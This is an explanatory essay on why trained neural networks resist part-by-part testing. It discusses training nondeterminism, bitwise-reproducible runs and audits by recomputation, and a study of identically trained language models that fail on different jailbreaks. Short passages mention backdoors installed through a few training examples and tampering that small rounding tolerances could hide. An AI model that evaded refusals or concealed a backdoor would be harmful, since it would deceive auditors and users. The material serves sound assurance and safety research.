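# Trained models that cannot be tested part by part: testing, certification and accountability

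## How software is tested in parts, and what training produces instead

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking each output against a specification, which is a statement of what the program should do. A specification helps a tester only if it is precise enough to determine whether a given output is right or wrong. Any sizable program accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so engineers build it out of modules. Each module has its own specification and a defined interface (the agreed form of its inputs and outputs), so a tester can check it alone before checking the assembled program.

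To build a neural network, a developer chooses a structure with many adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure adjusts those numbers until the outputs match a large collection of examples. Nobody writes modules, so nobody writes specifications for them. Neural networks now transcribe speech, read medical scans and steer cars. The people who must test them, certify them or answer for their failures have to find out how much of part-by-part testing still applies.

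### Why programmers divide programs

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) made the classic argument for dividing programs into parts in *Notes on Structured Programming*. He began by asking how anyone could know that his university's computer multiplied correctly. The circuit took two 27-bit numbers, so it had 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, and testing them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. Testing a sample is not enough, because it can miss a whole class of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that nobody can convincingly show a mechanism to be correct while treating it as a black box, and that the only hope lies in using its internal structure. His famous statement that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show ...", follows from this argument.

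The line is false if taken literally. As the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, trying every possible input proves a program right if there are few enough inputs to try. Good structure reduces the number of cases enough to make this possible. Dijkstra's group in Eindhoven had already used this approach to build an operating system, described in *The structure of the THE-multiprogramming system* (1968). They built it in levels, the lowest of which shared out the processor and dealt with the clock, while the next managed storage on a magnetic drum. The group tested each level thoroughly before adding another, and by the time they reached the drum, the clock mattered so little that one tester forgot it existed. Dijkstra wrote that if a single undivided piece of code had reacted to clock and drum signals in any order, the number of relevant states would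 have exploded and exhaustive testing "would have been an illusion". The testing was not yet complete when he wrote, and he reported that industrial software makers doubted the method would work outside a small university project.

David Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two ways to divide a small program into modules. The program takes lines of text and prints every rotation of every line in alphabetical order. The first design makes a module of each processing step (read, rotate, sort, print), and all of them rely on the same layout of characters in memory. The second confines each design decision to one module. If a programmer changes the memory layout, every module in the first design has to change, but only the line-storage module in the second. Parnas expected modules to let separate groups work at the same time, to allow drastic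 changes to one module without changes to the others, and to let a reader study the system one module at a time.

Parnas also noted that the two designs could end up as the same running program. They would still differ in their work assignments, interfaces and documents, because the runnable representation is needed only for running the program, and people need other representations to change and understand it. He considered a module "a responsibility assignment rather than a subprogram". On this view, much of what makes software modular is in what people wrote down alongside the code. The developer of a neural network has very little besides the runnable representation.

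Testing follows the same divisions. A unit test checks one module against its own specification, an integration test checks whether several modules work together, and a system test checks the whole system against its users' needs. Christian Kästner's textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (2025) presents the standard scheme, the V-model, which pairs each level of design with a level of test. Sometimes a proof can replace tests. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) gives the example of modern type systems, which let a programmer encode a module's specification in the code and have the compiler prove, before deployment, that the module meets it. Compositional verification means concluding that a whole system is correct from checks on its parts and on how they join.

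### Four hundred tests or a hundred million

Suppose an insurer's program sets a premium from four inputs: the driver's age, the car, the home district and the claims record. The specification divides each input into 100 classes and treats all members of a class alike, so one test per class is enough. Each input has its own module, which turns the class into a grade of low, medium or high risk. The four modules need 4 × 100 = 400 unit tests. The code that joins them receives only the grades, so a tester can try all 3⁴ = 81 combinations, for a total of 481 tests.

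If the program isn't divided into parts, any combination of the four inputs might get special treatment somewhere in the code, so the tester has to consider all 100⁴ = 100 million combinations. A fast computer could run that many tests overnight, provided something other than the program could supply the right answers. The bigger problem is how quickly the number of combinations grows as inputs are added. With ten inputs, the modular program needs 1,000 unit tests and 59,049 tests of the joining code. The undivided program has 10²⁰ combinations, which would take about three million years to test at a million tests a second.

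Dividing a program into modules reduces testing only if the modules pass on fewer classes than they take in. If each module passed its 100 classes on unchanged, the joining code would have to be tested on 100 million combinations, and the division would have saved nothing. Each module must also be very reliable. In *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra put the chance that a program of N components is right at no better than pᴺ, where p is the chance that any one component is right. If each of a hundred components has a 99 percent chance of being right, the whole program has at most about a 37 percent chance.

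### What the saving depends on

Testing 400 cases instead of 100 million is justified only if each part has a specification, the parts affect one another only through their interfaces, and each part behaves the same in any system as it did when tested alone.

Without specifications, there is no fact about which part is at fault. Dijkstra showed this in a talk in May 1976 with a three-step program that computed the remainder of a division and contained a planted bug. Changing either the second step or the third would fix the bug, so until someone specified what each step should achieve, the question of which one was wrong was, in his word, "void". Once he wrote down the intermediate results he wanted, the bug was clearly in the second step. He told a similar story about an early IBM computer, in which a small loop of instructions blew one of the machine's fuses and the manual did not mention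 the problem. The engineers and the programmers could blame each other, and neither side could be wrong until somebody decided what the machine should do.

Hidden channels between parts multiply the cases again. If the insurer's car module leaves a value in shared memory that the age module reads, the age module has 10,000 cases instead of 100. The channel can also lie outside the software. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) describes a house where separate controllers run the heater, the ceiling fan and the windows, and affect one another through the air in the room.

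A part can also fail to behave the same everywhere for more ordinary reasons. Kästner and his co-authors describe two add-ons for a blogging program. One replaces a bracketed weather tag with a forecast, and the other turns a colon followed by a bracket into a smiling face. Each works on a post that the other hasn't changed, but if both are installed, the smiley add-on may mangle the weather tag before the weather add-on gets to it.

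Ordinary software does not fully satisfy these conditions either, which is the main point of Kästner and colleagues. Most specifications are informal, and many exist only in somebody's head. *Specification Engineering*, a report from a research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, describes producing good ones as a longstanding problem. Engineers still divide their systems into parts, because no one can think about a large system all at once, and they rely on integration tests to catch problems that tests of the separate parts miss. But unlike with a learned system, when a dispute arises about a module in a tax program, someone can in principle write the missing specification on the spot and settle whose fault it was.

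### What training does

A neural network is a web of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. The developer chooses the wiring; the weights, which start out as random numbers, determine nearly everything about what the network does. Training adjusts them. For each example the computer calculates a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output lies from the desired one. It then works out, for every weight separately, how the loss L would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This is gradient descent, and for a weight w the rule is

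new w = w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η is the step size. One execution of the whole procedure is a training run, and the set of weights that it leaves behind, the thing a company actually deploys, is a checkpoint.

A network with two weights shows why training does not produce parts that can be tested separately. Suppose the output is w₂ × w₁ × x, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, and a training example requires an output of 3 for x = 1. The network gives 2. With the squared error as the loss, the gradients are −4 for w₁ and −2 for w₂, and a step size of 0.1 moves the weights to 1.4 and 2.2. The output is now 3.08, but the size of each weight's step depended on the value of the other weight. In a network with billions of weights, training likewise adjusts each weight according to its influence on the error, so every example can change every weight.

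The value 1.4 for w₁ can't be called correct or incorrect on its own, because any pair of weights whose product is 3 works perfectly, and a different random start would have led to a different pair. The update also changed the network's output for inputs far from the example that caused it. For x = 5, the network used to give 10 and now gives 15.4, although it was never trained on that input. Because updates spread in this way, a network can handle inputs it was not trained on, but repairing one answer also disturbs others.

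*Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020), a survey of research in the two fields, observes that large networks do have visible components. They consist of layers, and one can write down exactly how many numbers go into each layer and how many come out. This is only half an interface, because nobody has written down which numbers should come out. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) notes that the design of a learning system determines how it learns but not what it will learn.

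### What large data adds

Developers cannot say what a layer should produce, and usually they cannot say what the whole network should produce either, which is why they turned to training. Kästner writes that judging software always requires asking "Correct with regard to what?" For a function that returns the next calendar date, the answer is a short text, and one wrong date is a bug. For a model that looks for cancer in scans, developers have a general aim and a set of labelled scans. Kästner allows that these examples count as partial or implicit specifications, but no one can turn them into a rule that gives the right output for any new scan, and a single wrong answer is not grounds for rejecting the model.

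Examples also fit more rules than the one the developer had in mind. Scientific American recounts how Dean Pomerleau's early driving network, mounted in a van, became confused at a bridge. It took him extensive testing to find that it had been steering by the grass at the roadside. He wanted it to follow the road, but he had never specified this in a form that training could use, and following the grass worked just as well in the recorded drives.

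Pomerleau could have looked through his recordings, but developers now train large language models on something like ten trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need about 76,000 years to read them all, longer than it would have taken to test Dijkstra's multiplier exhaustively. No one has read all of that text, so no one can vouch that whatever it implies about how a model should behave is complete or free of contradictions.

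Dividing a system into separate learned models does not make it testable part by part. Kästner and his co-authors examine a system that captions photographs with three models, of which one lists the objects in the picture, one composes candidate sentences, and one picks the best. The interfaces are clean, and a different team could build each model. Yet when the system produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake" for a picture with no blender in it, all three models had contributed to the error and none was clearly at fault. For another picture, of a teddy bear, researchers corrected the object list by hand and the final caption got worse, because it now mentioned a person who was not there. This cannot happen in the same way in a tax program, where fixing one module may expose a bug elsewhere, but that bug was already there and someone can identify it. Without specifications for the separate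 models, nobody can know in advance whether improving one will improve the system.

### Boiten's argument

Eerke Boiten, professor of cyber security at De Montfort University Leicester, made the strongest statement of the claim that no one can test such models in parts, in a December 2024 article for BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT. He considers current AI unmanageable from an engineer's point of view. Boiten spent his first twenty years of research on formal methods, the use of logic to show that a system meets its specification.

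A system is compositional if people can understand it from the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. Its behaviour is emergent if even exact knowledge of the parts and their connections does little to explain what the whole does. In a large network, an exact formula gives the behaviour of every unit, but the formulas do not explain what the network does.

A network without components cannot be unit tested or integration tested, so testers can only test the whole system after it is built, and it has far too many possible inputs to try them all. In ordinary software, testers can at least measure coverage, meaning how much of the program the tests have exercised, and so find code that no test has run. But the entire network takes part in every computation, so a single test exercises all of it and coverage is meaningless. A programmer can fix one faulty module, whereas retraining a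 network to remove one error changes weights throughout the network and is likely to introduce new errors that are hard to find. Boiten adds that many of these systems are stochastic, so the same input can lead to different outputs, and a passed test shows only that the system can answer correctly. He concludes that testing the whole can never be more than "a drop in the ocean", and that professional responsibility requires engineers to keep such systems out of serious applications, except in limited roles where something else reliably detects their errors.

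Boiten argues from the structure of these models without giving measurements, and he overstates parts of the argument. He writes that regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change, is not possible, but anyone can run old tests on a new checkpoint. The tester does lose any reason to limit the repeat to one region of the model, which is a serious loss. Testers also have replies about coverage, some stronger than others. The larger weakness is in his informal definitions of "emergent" and "compositional", which he says himself are almost exact opposites. If so, the step from "emergent" to "not checkable by parts" is true by definition, and the argument depends on the premise that the behaviour of trained networks really is emergent and will stay so however closely anyone looks. Researchers who search for working parts inside trained networks are investigating that premise.

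### Three claims that run together

People debating how to test AI tend to confuse three complaints, each of which can be true without the others: that nobody can repeat a training run, that a trained model has no separately specified parts, and that the training data cannot serve as a specification.

Two training runs with the same data, code, architecture and settings usually end with different weights, because of random choices along the way and small differences in rounding. If an engineer removed every such source of chance from the two-weight network above, each run would start from 1 and 2 and arrive at exactly the same final weights. Training would then be repeatable, but w₁ would still have no function of its own.

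A system can be modular even if its weights differ each time it is trained. Suppose a developer trains one small network to add two digits and another to multiply them, each from a random start. The weights will vary from run to run, but each network has an exact specification and only 100 possible inputs. A tester can therefore quickly check every input to both networks, then join them through an interface that passes only digits.

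A full multiplication table for the ten digits is both a training set of 100 examples and a complete specification. A single network trained on it is still not divided into parts, but the tester knows the right answer for every input. If the adding network were trained on only a dozen sums, the data would not specify its task, because many rules besides addition fit those sums. That part would still be as checkable as before, because the tester could use arithmetic to find the right answers.

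The problems also differ in how much they hinder testing. When training cannot be repeated, the deployed checkpoint can still be tested, because it is a fixed file that anyone who has it can copy exactly and test as often as they like, but the results are harder to apply to the next checkpoint. A model without separate parts needs more tests. The lack of a specification is worse than either, because without one no test, whether of a part or of the whole, can be judged a pass or a fail. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* attributes the prevalence of bugs in learning systems to the lack of specifications and of ways to build systems that provably meet them, and suggests that the industry has relabelled some of those bugs "hallucinations". The paper welcomes progress in verifiable computing for machine learning, both in training and in use, but argues that such checks can cover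 only the characteristics people can specify.

### Three strengths of "impossible"

The word "impossible" can stand for at least three claims here, the safest of which is true by definition. If a module is a part that somebody gave an interface and a specification, then a network trained in one piece has no modules, because nobody defined any. This describes how the network was made, and leaves open whether someone could later find parts in it and write specifications for them. Parnas's observation that one running program can belong to two quite different designs is a reason not to rule this out.

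A more substantial position is that no one can test trained models part by part in practice today. Foretellix (2015), a blog about verification, held that learned systems are too opaque to check module by module. Five years later, *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* found that methods for verifying networks did not scale to realistic models. It also noted that verification of ordinary software had scaled largely through abstraction and compositional reasoning, and listed compositional verification of deep networks as research the field needed. Such claims can become outdated, so anyone who relies on them in a certification file has to check them against current methods.

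Neither Boiten nor Kästner and his co-authors offer the strongest form of the argument, a proof that no method of testing neural networks part by part could ever work. Such a proof could not cover all neural networks, because a person can set the weights by hand so that a network splits into two unconnected halves, each with an exactly specified function. It would have to be about the networks that training on large data produces, and it would first need a precise description of them. Boiten writes that he would love to see compositional approaches to neural networks, so he does not seem to think they have been proved impossible, although his phrase "foundational reasons" sounds like a claim that strong.

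## Checking whether a training run can be repeated, and how far repeats differ

With enough care, engineers can make two runs of the same training recipe (the data, code, architecture and settings) produce the same checkpoint, bit for bit. This largely answers the complaint that nobody can repeat a training run. Many developers do not ensure this, however, and two ordinary runs then produce models that score about the same on average but fail on different cases.

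### Where the randomness comes from

Much of the randomness in training is deliberate. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list the usual sources. The weights start as random numbers, and the program shuffles the training examples, often before every pass through them. It may also use data augmentation, which alters examples at random, for instance by flipping or cropping a picture, to get more variety from a small collection. Many networks also use dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step. All of these draw on a pseudo-random number generator, a procedure that turns one starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The same generator with the same seed produces the same sequence.

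Fixed seeds are not enough, because computers round. A computer stores about 16 digits of a number in the common double-precision format, so nearly every addition ends in a rounding, and the order of the additions affects the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, has an extreme example, in which 1e20 means a one followed by twenty zeros:

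(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

The sum of 0.1 and 1e20 has 22 digits, so in the first line the 0.1 is lost before the subtraction happens.

Training consists largely of long sums, and graphics processors (GPUs) split each sum among many small processors. In an atomic addition, each processor adds its share to a common total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on tiny differences in timing. The order can also depend on the kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. The software picks among several kernels according to the size of the job, and two kernels may add the same numbers in a different order.

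Repeats can differ further when they run on different makes of chip. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes the differences its team had to remove to train a language model that outsiders could check. Hardware can compute a × b + c with one rounding or with two. Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same seed gives different random numbers on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU, because each has its own generator. The number of machines also matters, because ordinary data-loading software changes the order of the examples when the cluster grows or shrinks.

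### One bit in one weight

Summers and Dinneen measured each source of randomness separately. They gave every source its own seed and, for each source, trained 100 models that differed only in that seed. The models were 14-layer image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They trained 700 models in total, including some that varied a combination of sources.

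The models got about 90 percent of the test pictures right, and the standard deviation of their accuracy was only 0.21 to 0.26 percentage points. Yet any two models disagreed, on average, on about 10.5 to 10.7 percent of the pictures, whichever source of randomness was varied. The rate was 10.7 percent with new initial weights and 10.5 percent with small timing effects in cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of low-level operations, although in one check those effects had changed the output of a single operation by only 0.003 percent. On 10,000 pictures, a rate of 10.7 percent means 1,070 disagreements. Each model makes about 1,000 mistakes, and as many as half of those can be on pictures that the other model gets right.

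To find out why such different sources had the same effect, Summers and Dinneen looked for the smallest change that would also produce it. They changed only the last bit of one weight in the first layer, which might turn −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313. After one pass through the data, the changed model's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.18 percentage points, and after three passes by 10.42. By the end of training their accuracies were close again, at 90.12 and 90.0 percent, but the models were different. Across 100 runs with one such change each, pairs of models gave different predictions for 10.6 percent of the pictures. So any source of randomness that changes any weight leads to the same divergence, almost regardless of the size of the change.

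This does not happen in a linear model, which has only one layer of weights. Its loss has a single lowest value, and training leads to it from any starting point. In the experiment, changing a bit altered no test predictions in the linear model, but adding one hidden layer brought the instability back. With several layers, the weights affect one another's steps, as in the two-weight network, so a small difference can grow from step to step.

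The experiment used small networks, but Summers and Dinneen got the same pattern from a larger image classifier and from a small language model, where pairs of models disagreed on about 17 percent of predictions. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, replicated the one-bit result but found that it depends on how long training lasts. In 2021, an engineer could switch off cuDNN's random behaviour, which reduced speed by about 15 percent, but could not control it with a seed.

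### What repeatability costs now

Any slowdown from making training repeatable matters most for large language models, because training one occupies many GPUs for weeks. The Chinese company DeepSeek made repeatability a design goal for DeepSeek-V4, a family of models whose largest has 1.6 trillion weights. DeepSeek (2026) reports that its kernels produce bit-for-bit identical results in pre-training (the long first stage on general text), in post-training (the shorter stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them) and in use, "with minimal performance overhead". Most of the differences between training runs came from the backward pass, the part of each step that works out how the loss depends on the weights, where many processors used atomic additions to build up the same total. DeepSeek's engineers gave each processor its own storage and had the results added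 in a fixed order.

*DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much adding numbers in a fixed order slows attention, the operation with which a language model relates each word of a text to the others. In FlashAttention-3, a widely used implementation, the deterministic backward pass did up to 37.9 percent less work in the same time. Qiang and colleagues traced the loss to bad scheduling, which left processors idle while they waited to add. A better schedule made the operation up to 1.28 times as fast. These figures are for the operation that a fixed order slows most, not for a whole training run, and Qiang and colleagues expect the other operations to slow only a little. They also describe deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry.

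A deterministic run gives the same bits each time on the same machine, but getting the same bits on different hardware is harder. To do this for a model with 1.6 billion weights, Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn fixed the order of every sum and, wherever chips differed, copied the behaviour of the least capable one. The fixed order is somewhat slower than the one the hardware would otherwise use. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for verifying outsourced training, gives a less optimistic account than DeepSeek. It states that exact replay remains hard to deploy where engineers have tuned everything for speed, and that the techniques that allow it can raise the cost or alter the training environment.

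Even a finished checkpoint can give different answers to the same question. Part of this is deliberate, because a chatbot usually draws each next word at random from the probable ones, but the answers may still differ when a tester switches that off. Willison (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, finds convincing a Thinking Machines post that attributes the remaining differences to batching. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. Willison, like many others, had previously blamed rounding combined with the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish. But a language model typically performs no atomic additions, the operations where that order would matter, while it answers.

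In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. Many answers agreed for hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words), and some agreed for all 512. But once a single token differed, nearly everything after it differed too, because the model bases each token on the ones before. SGLang, a popular serving program, has a mode that prevents this by adding numbers in the same order whichever requests are processed together. In a test where only one of eleven requests needed a repeatable answer, this mode cut the throughput for all eleven by 56 percent. Gond and colleagues instead let the server work normally, recompute recent tokens in a fixed order, and redo any that do not match. More than half of the requests needed no correction.

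*DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) greatly reduced the extra time needed to make output repeatable. Many fast kernels already give the same bits in any batch, and the differences arise because the software switches between kernels as the batch changes. DETENT fixes the few values that determine which kernel is used. On two language models, the larger with 70 billion weights, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another serving program. Without such a fix, changing only the load on the server changed the model's answers to 33 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

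Image generators behave the same way. Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested six in *Reproducible by Seed?* and found that an exact repeat always gave an identical picture, but running the same prompt and seed in a different batch usually gave a different one. Most of these different pictures were just as good, but some were visibly worse. Conde and colleagues want safety audits of generated images to report how the model was served.

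Repeating a run, or an answer, is now mostly a matter of engineering. Boiten counted the stochastic behaviour of these systems among the reasons why a passed test means so little. Servers with standard settings do behave this way, but the behaviour comes from the settings, and removing it added at most 17 percent to the time per token on the models that Xin and colleagues tested.

### What a repeatable run gives an assessor

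An assessor can check a repeatable run by recomputing it. Donaghy and colleagues published their training data, their code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. An auditor chooses a step, repeats it on an ordinary computer and compares the result with the published record bit by bit. Nobody could repeat the entire run on one machine, so many auditors each take some of the steps. The run ends in a single hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the underlying data changes.

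The match has to be exact for this to work well. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that an honest recomputation on other hardware may fail to match, so an auditor without exact methods has to tolerate small differences. Differences that small may be enough for someone to tamper with a model. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few training examples can be enough to install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

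Checking a sample of the steps gives limited protection for the same reason. If one step out of 100,000 is dishonest, an auditor who repeats 1,000 steps at random has a 1 percent chance of finding it. *ReplayAudit* (2026) examines a better way to choose which steps to repeat. The trainer must seal a record of the loss and the size of the weight updates, and the auditor uses it to decide which stretches of training to repeat.

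Recomputation shows that a checkpoint came from the declared data and code. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, compares it to reproducible builds in free software, where anyone can compile the published source code and check that the result is identical to the distributed program. Nobody can find out what went into a model with a trillion weights by reading them, so Hatta considers this kind of check the only audit available.

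Repeatable runs also help engineers find faults. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues) describes how a software bug or a failing chip can corrupt a training run without being noticed until much later. Developers often compare the run's loss (the model's error during training) with that of another run, but the loss is noisy, and one bad operation among millions barely affects it. If two runs should agree bit for bit, an engineer can look for the first operation where they differ. DeepSeek similarly uses determinism to find the causes of sudden spikes in loss.

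Being able to repeat a training run exactly does not show that the model is correct. If Dean Pomerleau had trained his driving network with bitwise reproducible software, every repeat would have produced a network that steered by the grass at the roadside, and an auditor could have confirmed each step of the training. Repeatability also does not divide a model into parts that can be tested separately, as the two-weight network showed.

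An exact repeat also gives no information about variation, because it produces the same model with the same strengths and weaknesses. To find out which of these come from the training recipe and which from chance in the one run, a developer has to train again with a different random seed.

### Equal scores, different mistakes

Alexander D'Amour and colleagues gave this problem its usual name, underspecification. A training recipe is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the developer's test data but behave differently in other ways. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) cites D'Amour's group for the finding that models trained with different seeds can have nearly the same accuracy and still disagree on individual predictions and on measured biases. The training data doesn't fully determine these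 predictions and biases, so they depend partly on the seed.

Jordan argues that much of the variation in test scores is harmless. He trained a small CIFAR-10 image classifier 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. With the longest training, accuracy averaged 94.42 percent, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. To see whether training many times and keeping the best model would help, he divided the test pictures into two halves. The quarter of the runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, because they had been lucky with the particular pictures in the first. The test scores had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, but Jordan estimated that it would be only 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of new pictures.

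He also proved that scores on a finite test set must vary between runs if the runs have class-wise calibration, a property that earlier researchers had found in neural networks. Calibration means, for example, that of all the pictures that 30 percent of runs label as cats, about 30 percent really do show cats.

The main step is short when there are only two possible answers. Take the cases for which a share q of the runs answers yes. Whether a run gets such a case wrong is like the toss of a weighted coin, with variance q(1 − q). By calibration, yes is the right answer for a share q of these cases, and there a share 1 − q of the runs is wrong. For the remaining cases no is right, and a share q of the runs is wrong. The average error rate is therefore

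q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

which is exactly twice the variance. Averaged over n test cases with independent errors, this gives

variance of the test score ≈ error rate / 2n

Jordan's full theorem adds a term for real differences in quality between runs, which was close to zero in his main experiment. For a model that is wrong 10 percent of the time, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.22 points on 10,000 test cases and 0.71 points on 1,000. He tested the formula on 511 two-way classification tasks, made by sorting the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups in every possible way, and its predictions matched the measurements very closely (R² = 0.996).

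An assessor who can test only one checkpoint can therefore expect its average accuracy to be close to that of any other run. But Jordan found two exceptions. He trained BERT-Base and BERT-Large, a smaller and a larger version of a language model, 1,000 times each to recognise when two sentences mean the same. The real standard deviation was 0.21 points for BERT-Base and 2.08 for BERT-Large. Some BERT-Large runs really were better than others, so it makes sense to train that model several times and keep the best run.

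The other exception is more troubling for certification. On photographs like those in the training data, the real standard deviation of an image classifier's accuracy across runs was 0.034 points. On sketches of the same kinds of object it was 0.257, and Jordan calculates that 50 runs would typically include two whose accuracy on sketches differs by more than a point. Runs that are interchangeable within a system's operating domain, the range of conditions in which it is meant to work, may behave differently outside it, and tests within that domain will not reveal this.

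His result is also about averages. Two equally accurate models still make different mistakes, and if one rejects someone the other would have accepted, that person may reasonably object that the seed decided the outcome.

### The same data and a different set of failures

Knowing which cases go wrong is especially important for refusals. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and testers use adversarial prompts, or jailbreaks, to find out when a model fails to refuse. Chang and colleagues asked whether a second model, trained on the same data, would fail on the same prompts.

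Chang and colleagues used 150 models with a billion weights each. Each of 25 data recipes was used for three pre-training runs with different seeds. The resulting 75 models each went through the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order. Chang and colleagues collected 20 responses from every model to every prompt and recorded how often the model did not refuse. They then correlated these failure rates between pairs of models, correcting for the noise that comes from having only 20 responses. A correlation of 1 means that two models' failure rates rise and fall together from prompt to prompt.

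| What the two models have in common | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pre-training run | 0.984 |
| The same pre-training data, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the run nor the data | 0.779 |

Changing the run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowers it by only another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 recipes. So most of what distinguishes a model's pattern of failures comes from its own run, although the data strongly influences how often it fails overall.

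Chang and colleagues also repeated one of the pre-training runs twice on their own hardware, using the original seed, initial weights and data order. The models from the original and the repeats correlated at 0.844. On that recipe, models from a single run correlated at 0.985 and models from runs with different seeds at 0.814. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to the company's training software, lists fixed seeds as the low-overhead way to make a run repeatable and treats bitwise-deterministic kernels as a separate goal. Going by this experiment, a developer who fixes only the seeds gets a model that is hardly closer to the original than one trained with a new seed. This is unsurprising given Summers and Dinneen's experiment with a single bit.

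Single runs can also mislead a developer who chooses between two training data recipes by training one model on each and comparing how often the models fail to refuse. Chang and colleagues checked such comparisons against the averages of all six models for each recipe, and 23.4 percent ranked the two recipes in the opposite order. A single model's failure rate had a standard error of 3.44 points as an estimate for its recipe, about as much as the recipes differed from one another. With three pre-training runs per recipe, the error fell to 1.99 points, as expected from averaging three independent runs (3.44/√3 ≈ 1.99).

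An error of 3.44 points is about a hundred times the variation that Jordan estimated for his image classifiers. The two results are compatible, because his estimate applies to test cases like those in the training data, and adversarial prompts are written to be unlike what a model has learned to refuse. Refusals probably vary for the same reason as his results on the sketches, though Chang and colleagues did not test that explanation.

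The main weakness of their study is that the models were small. They found the same pattern at 150 million, 300 million and one billion weights, but companies deploy far larger models. The models they tested also all came from one family. Larger experiments are expensive. Chang and colleagues cite a group that trained a seven-billion-weight model ten times, at about 15,000 GPU-hours per run. Until someone runs such an experiment with safety training included, an assessor of a larger model has no good reason to assume that a second run would fail on the same prompts.

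### Record, rerun, compare

An assessor should start with the record of how the model was made. Hatta's list of what determines a trained model is a good template. It contains the training code, the data, the settings and seeds, the random numbers actually drawn, the software versions, the hardware and the weights themselves. Some details can be obscure. For example, vLLM's documentation page *Reproducibility* explains how to make one kind of training run repeat bit for bit, and the steps include setting three environment variables and removing an attention library. For a model on a server, the record should also cover the type of GPU, the numerical precision and how the server forms batches. It should include a hash of the checkpoint to identify the exact file it describes.

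The next step is to rerun a short stretch of training with nothing changed and check whether the results match bit for bit. If they don't, either something is missing from the record or some operation is not deterministic. The assessor can also check the finished model by sending it the same questions when the server is idle and when it is busy, then comparing the answers.

Measuring variation takes complete training runs with new seeds. The refusal experiment showed that as few as three runs reduce the error considerably, but three give only a rough idea of the spread. Repeating post-training alone would be much cheaper but misleading. Models that shared a pre-training run correlated at 0.984, so an assessor who compared only those would conclude that the recipe determines almost everything. If nobody is willing to pay for a second pre-training run, the file should list the variation between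 runs as unknown.

Suppose a model accepts or rejects parts on a production line and is wrong on 5 percent of 10,000 test cases. By Jordan's formula, the finite test set alone should produce a standard deviation between runs of √(0.05/20,000), or about 0.16 percentage points. If five runs score within a few tenths of a point of one another, there is no sign of a real difference in average quality. If their standard deviation is a full point, nearly all of that variation reflects real differences, and the developer should find out why. If the developer chose the run with the best test score, that score probably overstates its quality, and the assessor should ask for a score on cases that weren't used to choose it. Counting the individual cases on which the runs disagree is also useful, as is repeating the comparison on data from the edge of the operating domain, where runs are likely to differ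 more.

Developers who find too much variation can reduce it. Summers and Dinneen averaged the predictions of 20 separately trained models, which took twenty times as much training as a single model. The disagreement between one such group and another was 2.0 percent, compared with 10.7 percent between single models. Averaging five snapshots from a single run took less computation and reduced the disagreement to 6.1 percent.

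A test result applies only to the checkpoint that was tested, so a certificate should include that checkpoint's hash. If the developer retrains the model and the hash changes, even with the same data and seed, the earlier results on refusals do not apply to the new checkpoint, and someone has to run those tests again. A claim about the training recipe needs evidence from several runs.

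## Looking for separately testable parts inside a trained network

Someone with a fixed checkpoint has to test it as a whole unless they can find parts inside it to test separately. Researchers have looked for such parts in trained networks, and have also changed the training so that they form. They call these parts modules, components or circuits, but whether a tester can use them matters more than the name.

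A usable part must meet four conditions, which follow from why ordinary modules save work. Together, the parts must make up the whole network, or some of it goes untested. Removing or replacing a part must have the effect its description predicts. The part must have a job that someone can write down as a specification, and it must do that job in every context. The car module in the insurer's program meets all four conditions.

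### Why single neurons fail

Neurons, the units that make up a network, usually have no single job, which makes them poor candidates for separate testing even though it is easy to switch one off. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic explain that a neuron often responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons that also help represent other concepts.

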